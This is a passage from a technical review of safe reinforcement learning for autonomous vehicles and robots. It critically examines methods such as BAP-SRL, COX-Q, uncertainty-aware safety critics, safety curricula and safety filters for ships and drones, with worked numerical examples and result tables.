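BAP-SRL had the lowest collision rate by a wide margin, and nearly all of its advantage over PPO came from having fewer collisions with the cyclist. The car behind never hit the PPO car, presumably because the PPO car seldom braked hard enough to cause a rear-end collision. BAP-SRL's low collision rate was not a result of driving slowly, since it averaged 13.3 km/h against 11.2 km/h for PPO-Lagrangian.

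But its constraints allowed one collision in 500 journeys with each road user, and it still exceeded that limit tenfold for the cyclist and twentyfold for the car alongside. No other method met all three limits either.

BAP-SRL also had the highest jerk of all nine methods. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the braking needed to resolve critical conflicts. They may be right, but the high jerk is hard to reconcile with their claim of "smoother conflict resolution", and harsh braking is risky with a tailgater 1 metre behind.

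GradS did slightly worse than having no constraints. This is surprising because the much safer CRPO variant works in nearly the same way. It also responds to one random constraint per update, but does not discard any beforehand. The reason may be that a collision cost and a near-miss cost for the same road user have similar gradients, so GradS often discards one of them. If it discards the collision cost, the car learns to reduce near misses without learning how bad a collision is. This would fit the learning curves, where Lian and colleagues report that GradS reduced near-miss costs but not collisions. They do not state the thresholds they used to decide which gradients conflict or agree. With better thresholds, GradS might have done as well as it did for Yao and colleagues.

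### How much the 9% can prove

Lian and colleagues state that they tested each method in 100 episodes, but some of their percentages cannot come from 100 episodes. A collision rate of 16.5% fits 33 collisions in 200 episodes, and 34.29% fits 24 in 70. The success rates for the three manoeuvres are consistent with the same totals. For CPO, they fit 5 successes in 16 left turns, 14 in 22 right turns and 27 in 32 straight crossings, which adds up to 70 episodes and 24 failures. The paper doesn't explain the different numbers of episodes, though they don't bias the comparison by themselves.

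With samples this small, chance matters. These are approximate 95% intervals for the three safest methods in the table:

| Method | Collisions | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP-SRL | 9 of 100 | 9% | 5% to 16% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 33 of 200 | 16.5% | 12% to 22% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 of 100 | 23% | 16% to 32% |

The gap of 14 percentage points between BAP-SRL and plain PPO-Lagrangian is unlikely to be due to chance in the test episodes, since its interval runs from roughly 4 to 24 points. The gap of 7.5 points between BAP-SRL and the CRPO variant could be due to chance, since its interval runs from just below 0 to 15.

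These intervals also assume that the trained policy is fixed. If Lian and colleagues retrained each method from a different random start, the results might change by more than the intervals indicate, as happened with the hopping robot that Wagner and colleagues trained. Lian and colleagues do not say how many training runs each figure is based on. They report BAP-SRL's collision rate as 9.00 ± 28.62, but 28.62 is the spread between episodes that score 0 or 100, not between training runs.

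Lian and colleagues break the same tests down by manoeuvre to illustrate what they call the method's "generalization capability". BAP-SRL succeeded in 91.67% of left turns, 91.67% of right turns and 90% of straight crossings. The other methods were less consistent. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, succeeded in 92.31% of left turns but only 65.79% of right turns. However, the car had practised all three manoeuvres at the same junction against the same kinds of opponent, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on other roads. It also read every road user's true position from the simulator. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors are noisy and that other objects can block their view.

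### Who decided that the cyclist comes first

Lian and colleagues also trained versions of BAP-SRL with parts missing. Without the prior, the collision rate rose to 23%, the same as for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Without the evidence from the current moment, it rose to 18%, and the average reward fell from 68 to 20, a drop they attribute to overcaution. When they kept both parts but gave all three road users the same fixed priority, the collision rate was 18%, and collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%. On these figures, BAP-SRL without the designers' order of priority has no advantage over the CRPO variant.

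This last test gives everyone a priority of −2, the lowest of the original three, which removes both the order of priority and much of the overall pressure on the car to be safe. With λ at 1 and no evidence either way, the cyclist's gate falls from 0.50 to 0.12, while the gate for the car behind stays at 0.12. Collisions with the other two vehicles rose from 7% to 9% when the cyclist lost priority, which would be odd if the three had merely been competing for attention. Setting every priority to 0 would have been a fairer test of whether the order itself matters.

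The car could not have learned that order, because a multiplier tracks how far the car has exceeded a budget, and every collision carries the same penalty of 50, whoever is hit. The designers had to decide that hitting a cyclist is worse than being hit by a tailgater. Their reason is that collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, are physically and ethically more serious.

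Their near-miss cost points the other way. It multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm, an idea that Lian and colleagues take from *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). That algorithm aims at a fair distribution of risk among all road users. Lian and colleagues, however, measure harm only by the change in their own car's speed:

harm = relative speed × m / (m + M)

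Here M is the mass of the car and m is the mass of the other road user. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist weighing 90 kg with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 7 metres per second, the car's speed changes by 0.4 metres per second and the cyclist's by 6.6. A bump at 3 metres per second from another 1,500 kg car changes the first car's speed by 1.5 metres per second, so under the formula it counts as nearly four times as harmful as hitting the cyclist. The cyclist's high fixed priority may partly offset this underrating.

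*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) warns that reducing risk from the automated vehicle's own perspective may increase it for others. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, avoid this problem by training a driving agent with a single cost that combines the probability and severity of harm to all road users. It seems better to put the ethical judgment in a harm formula than in a priority hidden in a gate, because other people can examine the formula and argue about it. The dilemma remains, however, because the formula still determines how much risk to the tailgater the car should accept to protect the cyclist.

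Public guidance on this order favours vulnerable road users. The United Kingdom's *The Highway Code* puts the road users most at risk in a collision at the top of its hierarchy, and gives the greatest responsibility to those whose vehicles can do the most harm. A European Commission expert group set out its advice in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), and Aalto University (2021) lists "redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users" among the group's recommendations.

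The priorities in BAP-SRL run in the same direction as this guidance, but neither source gives a number like −2. Nor can anyone tell from −2 how many rear collisions the car will trade for avoiding one collision with a cyclist, because that depends on how training turns out. The gates also exist only during training, so a regulator who wanted a different order of priorities would have to ask for a newly trained policy.

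A strict ranking would be easier to state. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces the risk to each in turn, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks a car's aims in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. But one ranking may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against the traffic because progress can come before the rules of the road. The paper's algorithm starts with a default order of rules and swaps groups of them until the order best matches people's judgments of sample journeys. This gives the public some say, but somebody must still choose whom to ask. That choice can matter, because the Moral Machine experiment, which Li and Okhrin cite, found that views on whom a car should spare vary widely between cultures.

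## Looking for better routes without exceeding the cost budget

A robot learns only from the actions it takes, so what it tries affects both how much it learns and how many accidents it has. Most of the methods described so far change how the policy learns from experience, and leave exploration to small random variations in the robot's actions. Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning), instead steers the robot towards actions that might be better than its usual ones, and limits the cost of trying them.

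COX-Q is *off-policy*, which means it stores records of past actions and learns from them repeatedly. PPO and CPO are *on-policy* and learn only from new experience.

### Optimism about reward and cost

Suppose that a building has a long corridor the robot knows well and a short one it has barely tried. COX-Q trains five separate reward critics and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty:

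optimistic reward = average estimate + β × standard deviation

Suppose the critics' estimates average 6 for the long corridor, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5 for the short one, with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 3, the setting for the navigation tasks, the optimistic values are 6.3 and 8, so the robot tries the short corridor. If it turns out to be slow, the estimates for it converge on a lower value and the robot goes back to the long one. This is *optimism under uncertainty*, and it works well when the worst outcome is a wasted trip.

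Cost is uncertain too, and an optimistic estimate of it is the expected cost minus three standard deviations. A corridor with an estimated cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 then has an optimistic cost of 0.2. Places the robot knows less about therefore look both more rewarding and safer. ORAC, a 2025 method that explores this way, does not limit the cost incurred while collecting data.

COX-Q also uses the optimistic cost, but only to set the direction of exploration. It uses the average estimate to set how far to go.

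### How far an exploratory action may go

At each step the policy proposes an action, such as a speed and a steering angle, and COX-Q shifts it slightly before the robot takes it. If the predicted future cost is within budget, COX-Q shifts the action in the direction that raises the optimistic reward fastest. If the predicted cost is over budget, the algorithm starts from g_r − λg_c, as a Lagrangian update does, but here g_r and g_c describe how the optimistic reward and cost change with the action, not with the policy network's weights.

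COX-Q detects a conflict if this direction would lower the reward estimate or raise the cost estimate. In that case, it replaces the direction with the closest one that does neither, a calculation that Li and colleagues call Policy-MGDA.

Suppose the robot is near a person. Driving faster adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the cost per unit of speed, while steering towards the open side adds 1 to the reward and nothing to the cost. Then g_r = (2, 1) and g_c = (1, 0). If the policy varies speed and steering equally, the correction works like this:

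| λ | Initial direction | Change in reward | Change in cost | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | +3 | +1 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | (−0.6, 1.2) |

At λ = 1 the robot steers away without speeding up. At λ = 3 it also slows down, but steers enough to keep the reward estimate unchanged.

The length of the shift depends on the remaining budget. In the navigation tasks, the budget is 10 per episode of 400 steps. With a discount factor of 0.975, this corresponds to a limit of 1.0 on the critics' cost predictions. If the average cost estimate is 0.8 and each unit of shift in the chosen direction adds 0.4, the shift can be at most half a unit. If the estimate is above 1.0, COX-Q cancels any shift that would raise it. Such shifts can occur even after the correction, because the correction used the optimistic cost.

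This check cannot control the total cost by itself, because each prediction covers only one deviation followed by a return to the robot's usual policy, whereas COX-Q may deviate at every step. A second control therefore shrinks the maximum shift when the average cost of recent records is over budget and enlarges it when the average is under.

Both controls depend on the cost critics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not effectively control the cost of exploration while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training, when the robot also navigates worst.

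### Accidents in training and in tests

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with on-policy and off-policy methods on walking robots with speed limits, navigation tasks and simulated driving. With the walking robots, COX-Q kept the cost of training near or below the budget, and its test costs were almost zero. The other methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. (The paper gives this budget as 5 in one place and 25 in others.)

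The navigation tests used five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with ten runs each. COX-Q's reward was similar to or higher than that of the other off-policy methods, and clearly higher on the three harder tasks. Its costs in training and testing eventually settled below the budget. Most of the improvement came from better critics, though even these underestimated the cost early in training, so the robots exceeded their budget. The results hardly changed when Li and colleagues replaced COX-Q's careful exploration with ORAC's or removed it. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, which they attribute partly to the sparse obstacles.

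Exploration was harder in the driving tests. A car had to overtake on a highway, or turn left at a crossroads or T-junction without traffic lights. An accident added 10 to the cost, and the budget was an average of 0.01 per drive, which allows one accident in 1,000 drives. Li and colleagues set the budget this low so that the car would count as over budget throughout training and the conflict correction would stay active. Each method was trained once for 512,000 steps, or about 36 hours of driving, and then tested on 2,000 drives.

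The table counts collisions and departures from the road as accidents. CAL is an earlier method that deliberately estimates costs on the high side. The version of ORAC here has the same type of critics as COX-Q, so the two differ mainly in how they explore.

| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Training accidents | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Overtaking | Test accidents | 193 | 100 | 103 |
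| Overtaking | Test drives that ran out of time | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Crossroads | Training accidents | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Crossroads | Test accidents | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| Crossroads | Test drives that ran out of time | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Training accidents | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| T-junction | Test accidents | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| T-junction | Test drives that ran out of time | 17 | 86 | 5 |

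Limiting exploration cut training accidents by 48% to 69% compared with ORAC, and the trained car was much less likely to get stuck. But CAL had fewer training accidents than COX-Q in every scenario. At the crossroads, COX-Q had 384 more accidents than CAL in training and 10 fewer in 2,000 test drives. If the training had taken place on a real road, the trained car would have needed about 77,000 drives to make up for the extra accidents, compared with about 2,700 for overtaking. These differences could change with another training run.

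COX-Q also far exceeded its budget of two accidents in 2,000 drives. Its car had an accident about every two minutes while learning to cross the junction, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

Li and colleagues also tried other costs. When leaving the road had a lower cost than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding the collision. Adding a warning signal such as time to collision sped up early learning, but the car performed worse after training, possibly because the signal directed it towards some kinds of danger and restricted its exploration. This is some evidence against the dense penalties that helped Abouelazm and colleagues, although Li and colleagues give no figures for the effect.

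### How one accident can close a corridor

Underestimated costs lead a robot into danger, and the accidents that follow help to correct the estimates. Overestimated costs can last much longer.

Suppose the short corridor leads to contact with a person on 2% of trips, and the budget allows 5%. The robot estimates the rate by dividing contacts by trips, and avoids the corridor when the estimate exceeds 5%. If it bumps into someone on its third trip, the estimate is 33%. Another 17 trips without contact would bring it down to 5%, but the robot never makes them. A single contact at any point in the first 19 trips has the same effect, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or 32%. Nearly a third of such robots would permanently give up a corridor that was well within their budget. (A large collision penalty can likewise stop a novice from getting the practice it needs.)

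Some methods deliberately overestimate danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to predict a higher chance of failure for actions the current policy proposes than for those in the stored records. This partly protects against the underestimation that affected COX-Q, and the paper proves a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. It also describes a trade-off between safety and policy improvement.

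*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) adds that inflated cost estimates can hide the difference between good and bad actions. If passing a hazard on the left has a cost of 0 and passing on the right has a cost of 1, the policy should learn to go left. If the critic estimates those costs at 4.0 and 4.1, the policy learns almost no preference for either side. When the Lagrange multiplier is also large, every action near the hazard is heavily penalised, and learning stalls.

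The Uncertain Safety Critic is more conservative about some stored records than others. For each record, the algorithm estimates how much a small change to that record would alter the critic. A large effect means the critic is uncertain there, so the algorithm pushes its cost estimate up more strongly. It doubles the push if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The algorithm then adjusts the estimates for the most uncertain records towards those of similar records that the critic predicts with confidence.

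This should give sharper estimates in familiar places, but it is not clear that it would lead the robot to use the corridor again. After three visits and one accident, the corridor's estimated cost is both high and uncertain, so the method makes the robot most cautious there. The adjustment from similar records might help if the robot knows of other safe corridors, but calculations on old data cannot replace another visit.

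Bethell and colleagues compared five versions of an off-policy algorithm. The table shows four of them on the three harder navigation tasks, all with a cost limit of 5, and each cell gives the reward followed by the cost. The fifth version, which used the new critic without the adjustment from similar records, had higher costs than the full version on all three tasks.

| Task for the Car robot | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
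|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, crowded | 8.74, 5.36 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| Button, some hazards | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| Button, crowded | 7.51, 10.30 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |

The new critic earned the highest reward on all three tasks, but its cost was above the limit on each. Bethell and colleagues highlight a reduction in violations of about 40%, which is relative to the robot with no safety critic. Compared with the conservative critic, the new one had a slightly lower cost on two tasks and a higher cost on the third.

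The results also don't fully fit the explanation. On the crowded Button task, the robot that seems most overcautious had the ordinary critic, not the conservative one. On the crowded Goal task, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's cost map with the true one. The error in the slopes was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for the new one. Conservatism distorted the slopes badly, yet the robot with the conservative critic earned nearly as much reward as the one with the new critic.

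*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing visits more directly, with a reward that keeps an agent moving along the edge of the region it knows. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent did this while still heading for its goal. However, it received the exact uncertainty at each point, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### Learning which actions to rule out

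An agent can also learn which actions to avoid in each state and explore freely among the rest. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) proposed an early version of this approach, CERES, in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*. It needs examples of acceptable and unacceptable actions, which are hard to obtain because a crash does not show which earlier action caused it.

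When a car hits a wall, its last action was clearly bad, and the actions long before the crash were clearly acceptable, because the car survived for a set number of steps after them. The actions in between are uncertain, because the car may already have been going too fast to stop, or it may have had room to stop but didn't brake. CERES restarts the simulation from these uncertain states with a second policy that learns only to survive. If this recovery policy survives for the set number of steps, CERES labels the action that led to the state, and all earlier ones, as acceptable. If it keeps failing, CERES labels that action and all later ones as bad.

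A network learns from these examples to set limits on the action in each state, and the algorithm replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Because the limits are unreliable at first, CERES applies them only some of the time, then applies them more often as they classify more of the examples correctly.

CERES can make the same mistake as the robot in the corridor. If the recovery policy has not yet learned to brake well, it may crash from a state where a better policy could have stopped, and the algorithm will then label an acceptable action as bad. Pham and colleagues got good results when they applied the limits only to the main policy and left the recovery policy free. This allows the algorithm to keep collecting new evidence but leads to more crashes.

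CERES was tested on a simulated agent that had to reach a target among randomly placed obstacles. It learned better than plain PPO when only the network that set the limits received observations of the obstacles, which left the main policy to learn how to find the target. When the main policy received all the observations, the task was difficult for both methods. The comparison covers only reward, so it does not show how many crashes the recovery policy needed.

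### Starting with safe tasks

A teacher who can choose the robot's tasks can keep it away from danger until it has some skill. In a *curriculum*, tasks become harder as the robot improves, but increasing the difficulty gradually is not necessarily safe. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze. The robot starts at the bottom left and must learn to reach goals along the top, with a hazardous area in between. An existing curriculum method, CURROT, moves the practice goals steadily towards the top and places many of them inside the hazard. The robot then learns either to drive through the hazard or to stay away from it and fail to reach the goals.

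Their own method, SCG, chooses practice goals in three phases:

1. It favours goals that the robot can pursue at low cost, even if the reward is also low.
2. Once costs are low enough, it favours goals with high rewards.
3. Once rewards are high enough as well, it moves towards the final goals, using only those that the robot can reach with both a high reward and a low cost.

In the maze, this moves the goals up the right-hand side, around the hazard.

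Koprulu and colleagues measure safety during training by summing how far the expected cost exceeds the budget in each episode. Safe episodes count as zero, so they don't offset unsafe ones. On the maze and two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a budget of zero, SCG was the only method whose final policies had no cost and the highest success rate on every task. It also had the lowest total excess among the methods that learned each task properly.

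That qualification matters because a robot that barely moves has few accidents. In the maze, robots that practised only the final goals had the lowest excess but did not learn reliably. When Koprulu and colleagues removed SCG's first phase in another task, several runs ended with unsafe policies.

Every method in the comparison used PPO-Lagrangian to train the robot. Since the multiplier cannot fall when the budget is zero, SCG may have helped partly by keeping the multiplier small. SCG offers no guarantee, and it takes longer to find safe goals if the initial ones are dangerous. It also requires a teacher that can move the goals, which is easy in a simulator and often possible in a warehouse, but much harder in traffic.

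### What safe exploration requires

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) states that an agent with no information about its environment cannot be sure of avoiding violations while it explores. If one of two identical doors opens onto a staircase, no algorithm can determine which door the robot should try first. The agent needs some prior knowledge, usually a policy already known to be safe.

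Such a policy helps because the budget limits average cost. Suppose the long corridor leads to contact on 1% of trips and the budget is 5%. Even if the short corridor led to contact every time, the robot could use it on 4% of its trips and stay within budget. At that rate, the robot that gave up on the short corridor after three trips could make the 17 further trips it needed in about 425 deliveries.

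*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that starts with a known safe policy and follows it until it has enough data. It then considers only policies whose cost fits the budget even on a pessimistic estimate, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. The algorithm guarantees, with a probability the designer chooses, that every policy it uses has an expected cost within the budget.

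The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and a known policy with an expected cost c⁰ strictly below the budget d. The total reward lost over K episodes, compared with the best permitted policy, then grows roughly in proportion to

√K / (d − c⁰)

so the average loss per episode shrinks as the robot learns. If the margin d − c⁰ is half as large, the robot needs four times as many episodes for the same bound on the average loss.

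The formulas that determine when to leave the safe policy are extremely conservative. For a robot with 100 possible positions, four actions, 20 steps per delivery and a margin of 0.04, they require roughly 200 trillion deliveries at 99% confidence, even if every delivery passes through the same positions. A practical version would have to provide less certainty or use more knowledge of the building.

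A second algorithm from Liu, Zhou and colleagues requires only that a safe policy exists and that its cost is known. It keeps the total excess cost below a limit that does not grow with the number of episodes. But very safe episodes can cancel out dangerous ones in this total, unlike in the total used in the curriculum study.

Huang and colleagues' result on the number of samples is more encouraging. Their agent first explores without any reward, then must find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward and safety constraint it receives. If it is given a safe policy with a known margin, and the constraints always leave some room, it needs no more episodes than comparable methods without safety constraints, apart from constant factors. The proof covers small problems with a table of states and some larger ones with a simple mathematical structure. The minimum number of samples that safe exploration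 requires is a separate problem, which *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) leaves for future research.

Neither guarantee applies when the budget is zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero and there is no margin left for experiments. A robot that must never touch anyone can try a new corridor only if it already knows the attempt is safe.

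## Ships and aircraft trained behind a safety filter

A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe, so an untrained agent can practise without accidents. But an agent that never experiences an accident may not learn to avoid accidents without the filter.

### The smallest correction that keeps a margin

One type of filter uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that measures the vehicle's safety margin. The vehicle is safe as long as h is not negative. Among the actions that satisfy the following condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

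rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive setting. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as less of it remains.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall minus 1, and α is 0.5 per second. If the robot drives straight at the wall, the filter limits its speed to 0.5h. The policy proposes 1.5 metres per second. At 5 metres from the wall, the limit is 2 metres per second, so the filter changes nothing. At 2 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and the filter slows the robot to that speed. After that, h halves every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero.

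This works only if the robot can change speed almost instantly. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) gives the general requirement that in every safe state, at least one available action must satisfy the condition. A heavy vehicle moving fast 1.1 metres from the wall has a positive margin but no such action, so h must also account for braking.

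In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) calculate how close two aircraft would come if both did everything possible to stay apart, then subtract the required separation to get the margin h. Two aircraft flying fast towards each other can therefore have a small margin even when far apart. They do this calculation before the flight for every combination of relative position, heading and speed, and it took less than an hour.

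### Checking for a way out

A *predictive safety filter* does its planning while the vehicle is moving. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, built one for a simulated model ship, based on a 2021 design by Wabersich and Zeilinger. At every time step, the filter goes through this procedure:

1. It takes the ship's current state and the thrust and turning force that the agent proposes.
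2. It looks for a 25-second plan that keeps the ship at a safe distance from all obstacles and begins as close as possible to the proposal.
3. It accepts only plans that end in a state from which a known backup controller could keep the ship safe indefinitely.
4. It carries out the first action of the plan, then starts again.

If a safe plan can begin with the agent's own action, the filter doesn't change that action. Otherwise it usually steers the ship away instead of slowing it down, because it is set to count a change of thrust as a much larger correction than a change of turning force. A calculation took less than 10 milliseconds on average.

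Because the filter makes the smallest possible correction, it intervenes as late as possible. Vaaler and colleagues observe that the ship gets very close to obstacles before the filter acts.

### A ship that never crashed

In the simplest task, the ship had to follow a 500-metre path with eight round obstacles scattered around it. An agent trained with ordinary PPO crashed in about 40% of episodes during the first 200,000 of its million training steps. With the filter on, the agent never crashed.

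This made the collision penalty useless, because the agent never received it. Two other penalties could still signal danger. The *proximity penalty*, a dense penalty based on the ship's laser scanner, grows as an obstacle gets closer and gives more weight to obstacles straight ahead. The *filter penalty* is proportional to the size of each correction.

Vaaler and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of these penalties, always with the filter on. They then switched the filter off and tested each agent in 100 random environments with fixed obstacles.

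| Penalties during training | Episodes without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Filter penalty | 94% |
| Proximity penalty | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

The agent trained without penalties had no incentive to avoid obstacles. If it proposed a course into one, the filter steered the ship round it, and the agent still received its reward for progress.

Vaaler and colleagues attribute the proximity penalty's advantage to its more direct relation to what the ship senses. A shorter laser reading immediately increases the penalty. The filter penalty applies only when a collision is imminent, so the agent has to learn which readings tend to come before a correction. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is only 6 collisions against 1, which could be due to chance.

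In this task, the PPO agent trained without a filter avoided collisions in 98% of its test episodes. The agents trained with the filter and the proximity penalty did about as well, and they did not crash during training. An agent can therefore learn to avoid obstacles behind a filter, provided that it gets some other signal about them, such as the penalty.

*CBF-RL* (2025) reports a similar result for a barrier filter. Agents trained with the filter alone performed well while it was on and much worse without it. In one example from more than 1,000 random test environments, only the agent trained with both the filter and a safety term in its reward reached the goal without the filter.

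Researchers disagree about whether this dependence matters. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that filtering need not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach, if the same filter stays on after training. *FAITH* (2026) likewise leaves safety out of the task reward and treats the filter as part of the agent's environment. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), keeping the same filter lets the policy learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. On this view, the 23% is not a defect, because that ship should always sail with its filter on.

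The disagreement also affects which action the agent should learn from. Suppose the agent proposes to go straight, the filter turns the ship left, and all goes well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends that the critic learn from the executed action, the left turn, because otherwise it credits a good outcome to an action that never happened. If the filter is permanent, however, the agent can also learn from the proposed action, because proposing to go straight does lead to a safe left turn. Those lessons become misleading only if someone removes the filter.

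Corrections can also become rarer on their own. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a filter for a drifting car that made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later. The agent learned faster with the filter than without it.

### Three aircraft and no safe turn

A filter that can handle any single danger may have no safe action available when there are two at once. Suppose an aircraft must turn left at 2 degrees per second or more to keep its distance from a second aircraft, and right at 1 degree per second or more to keep its distance from a third. It could easily make either turn, but it can't meet both requirements at the same time.

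Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with three simulated air taxis. Any two of them can pass each other safely from their starting positions if the third is absent. When all three fly, they come closer together than the required separation, even though each is trying to avoid the others. Control engineers call such a position a *leaky corner*.

Air taxis are especially prone to this problem because they cannot stop in flight. The simulated taxis cruise at 57 metres per second and must stay at or above 30. Slowing to that minimum at their braking limit of 1 metre per second squared takes 27 seconds and almost 1.2 kilometres. Turning is quicker, but their tightest turn at cruising speed has a radius of 570 metres.

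A single barrier function for all the aircraft would solve the problem, but each additional aircraft makes the calculation so much larger that it soon becomes impractical. Choi and colleagues instead have each aircraft's filter deal only with the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger, and they train the policies to avoid crowded positions beforehand.

To define "crowded", they calculate the distance beyond which an aircraft can avoid another even if the other flies as badly as possible. For a required separation of 2,200 feet, this *conflict range* is 4,600 feet. One neighbour inside the range is acceptable, because the two can coordinate. If there are two or more, the aircraft pays a penalty for each of them that is getting closer:

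(conflict range − distance) × (distance × closing speed)

The small drones in the experiments have a conflict range of 1 metre. Suppose one neighbour is 0.8 metres away and approaching head-on at 0.5 metres per second, while another is 0.6 metres away and leaving. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, all of it for the first neighbour. If the second neighbour were outside the range, there would be no penalty.

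This *conflict penalty* does not punish the drone for breaking the separation rule, which the filter enforces. Choi and colleagues argue that an indirect penalty like this makes the agents less overcautious.

The filter could also interfere with learning, so the researchers introduced it through a curriculum. For the first half of training, the agents flew without a filter or a safety penalty. The filter then came on with a required separation of zero, which increased to its full value as training continued. This curriculum does not prevent accidents in the first half of training, so it suits a simulator.

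### Nine ways to train a drone

Choi and colleagues compared nine variants of their training method in simulation. All the drones flew with the filter on during the tests, and none broke the separation rule unless it started too close to another drone. The results therefore show how efficiently the drones flew and how often they got into crowded positions, but not how safely they would fly without the filter.

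In the most demanding scenario, each of six drones had to pass three waypoints, and all six shared the first two. The last column shows how often a drone had several neighbours inside its conflict range.

| Filter in training | Curriculum | Penalty | Waypoints reached | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| No | No | Too close to another drone | 2.06 | 19.7% |
| No | No | Conflict | 2.26 | 19.7% |
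| Yes | No | None | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Too close to another drone | 2.27 | 17.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Negative barrier value | 2.32 | 15.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Filter corrections | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict | 2.42 | 15.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training with the filter and the curriculum. Adding the conflict penalty raised the number of waypoints reached from 2.33 to 2.42, but each figure has a spread of 0.20. In a scenario with three drones, the version without the penalty reached slightly more waypoints.

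Drones penalized for filter corrections had by far the fewest conflicts, but they also reached the fewest waypoints. A likely reason is that the filter intervenes when drones get close together, which drones that share waypoints cannot avoid, so the easiest way to escape the penalty is to stay away from the waypoints.

The same kind of penalty had made the model ship much safer. But Vaaler and colleagues measured collisions with the filter off, while Choi and colleagues measured progress with it on. The hesitant drones might well have been the safest of the nine if their filters had failed, but nobody tested this.

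Adding a filter only after training can also be inefficient. In a flight with three real drones, agents trained by the full method finished in 12.95 seconds. Agents trained without the filter but flown with it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing, and that drone had to circle back.

The conflict penalty made a larger difference for the air taxis. Choi and colleagues simulated busy traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, with eight aircraft merging into one corridor or sixteen using two crossing corridors. They ran 25 random episodes for each method. The table gives the share of recorded flight data with near collisions, meaning distances below the required separation.

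| Training | Merging: time | Merging: near collisions | Crossing: time | Crossing: near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter and curriculum | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter, curriculum and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios. Compared with no safety training, it also more than halved near collisions in the merging scenario but barely changed them where the corridors crossed.

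Agents trained with the filter but without a penalty had the worst figure in the table, with more than twice as many near collisions at the crossing as agents that had never trained with the filter. They had trained in groups of four, where the filter could perhaps get them out of most of the tight positions they flew into. With sixteen aircraft, it may have failed more often. Near collisions were rare, though, and Choi and colleagues do not report how much the number varied between episodes.

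### Filters that bring the robot to a halt

A filter can prevent every collision and still keep a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a round pillar stands directly between the robot and the goal. The policy's command is to drive forwards, and the filter reduces the speed to almost zero. Going left or right would also be safe, but the filter makes the smallest safe change to the command, so the robot stays where it is.

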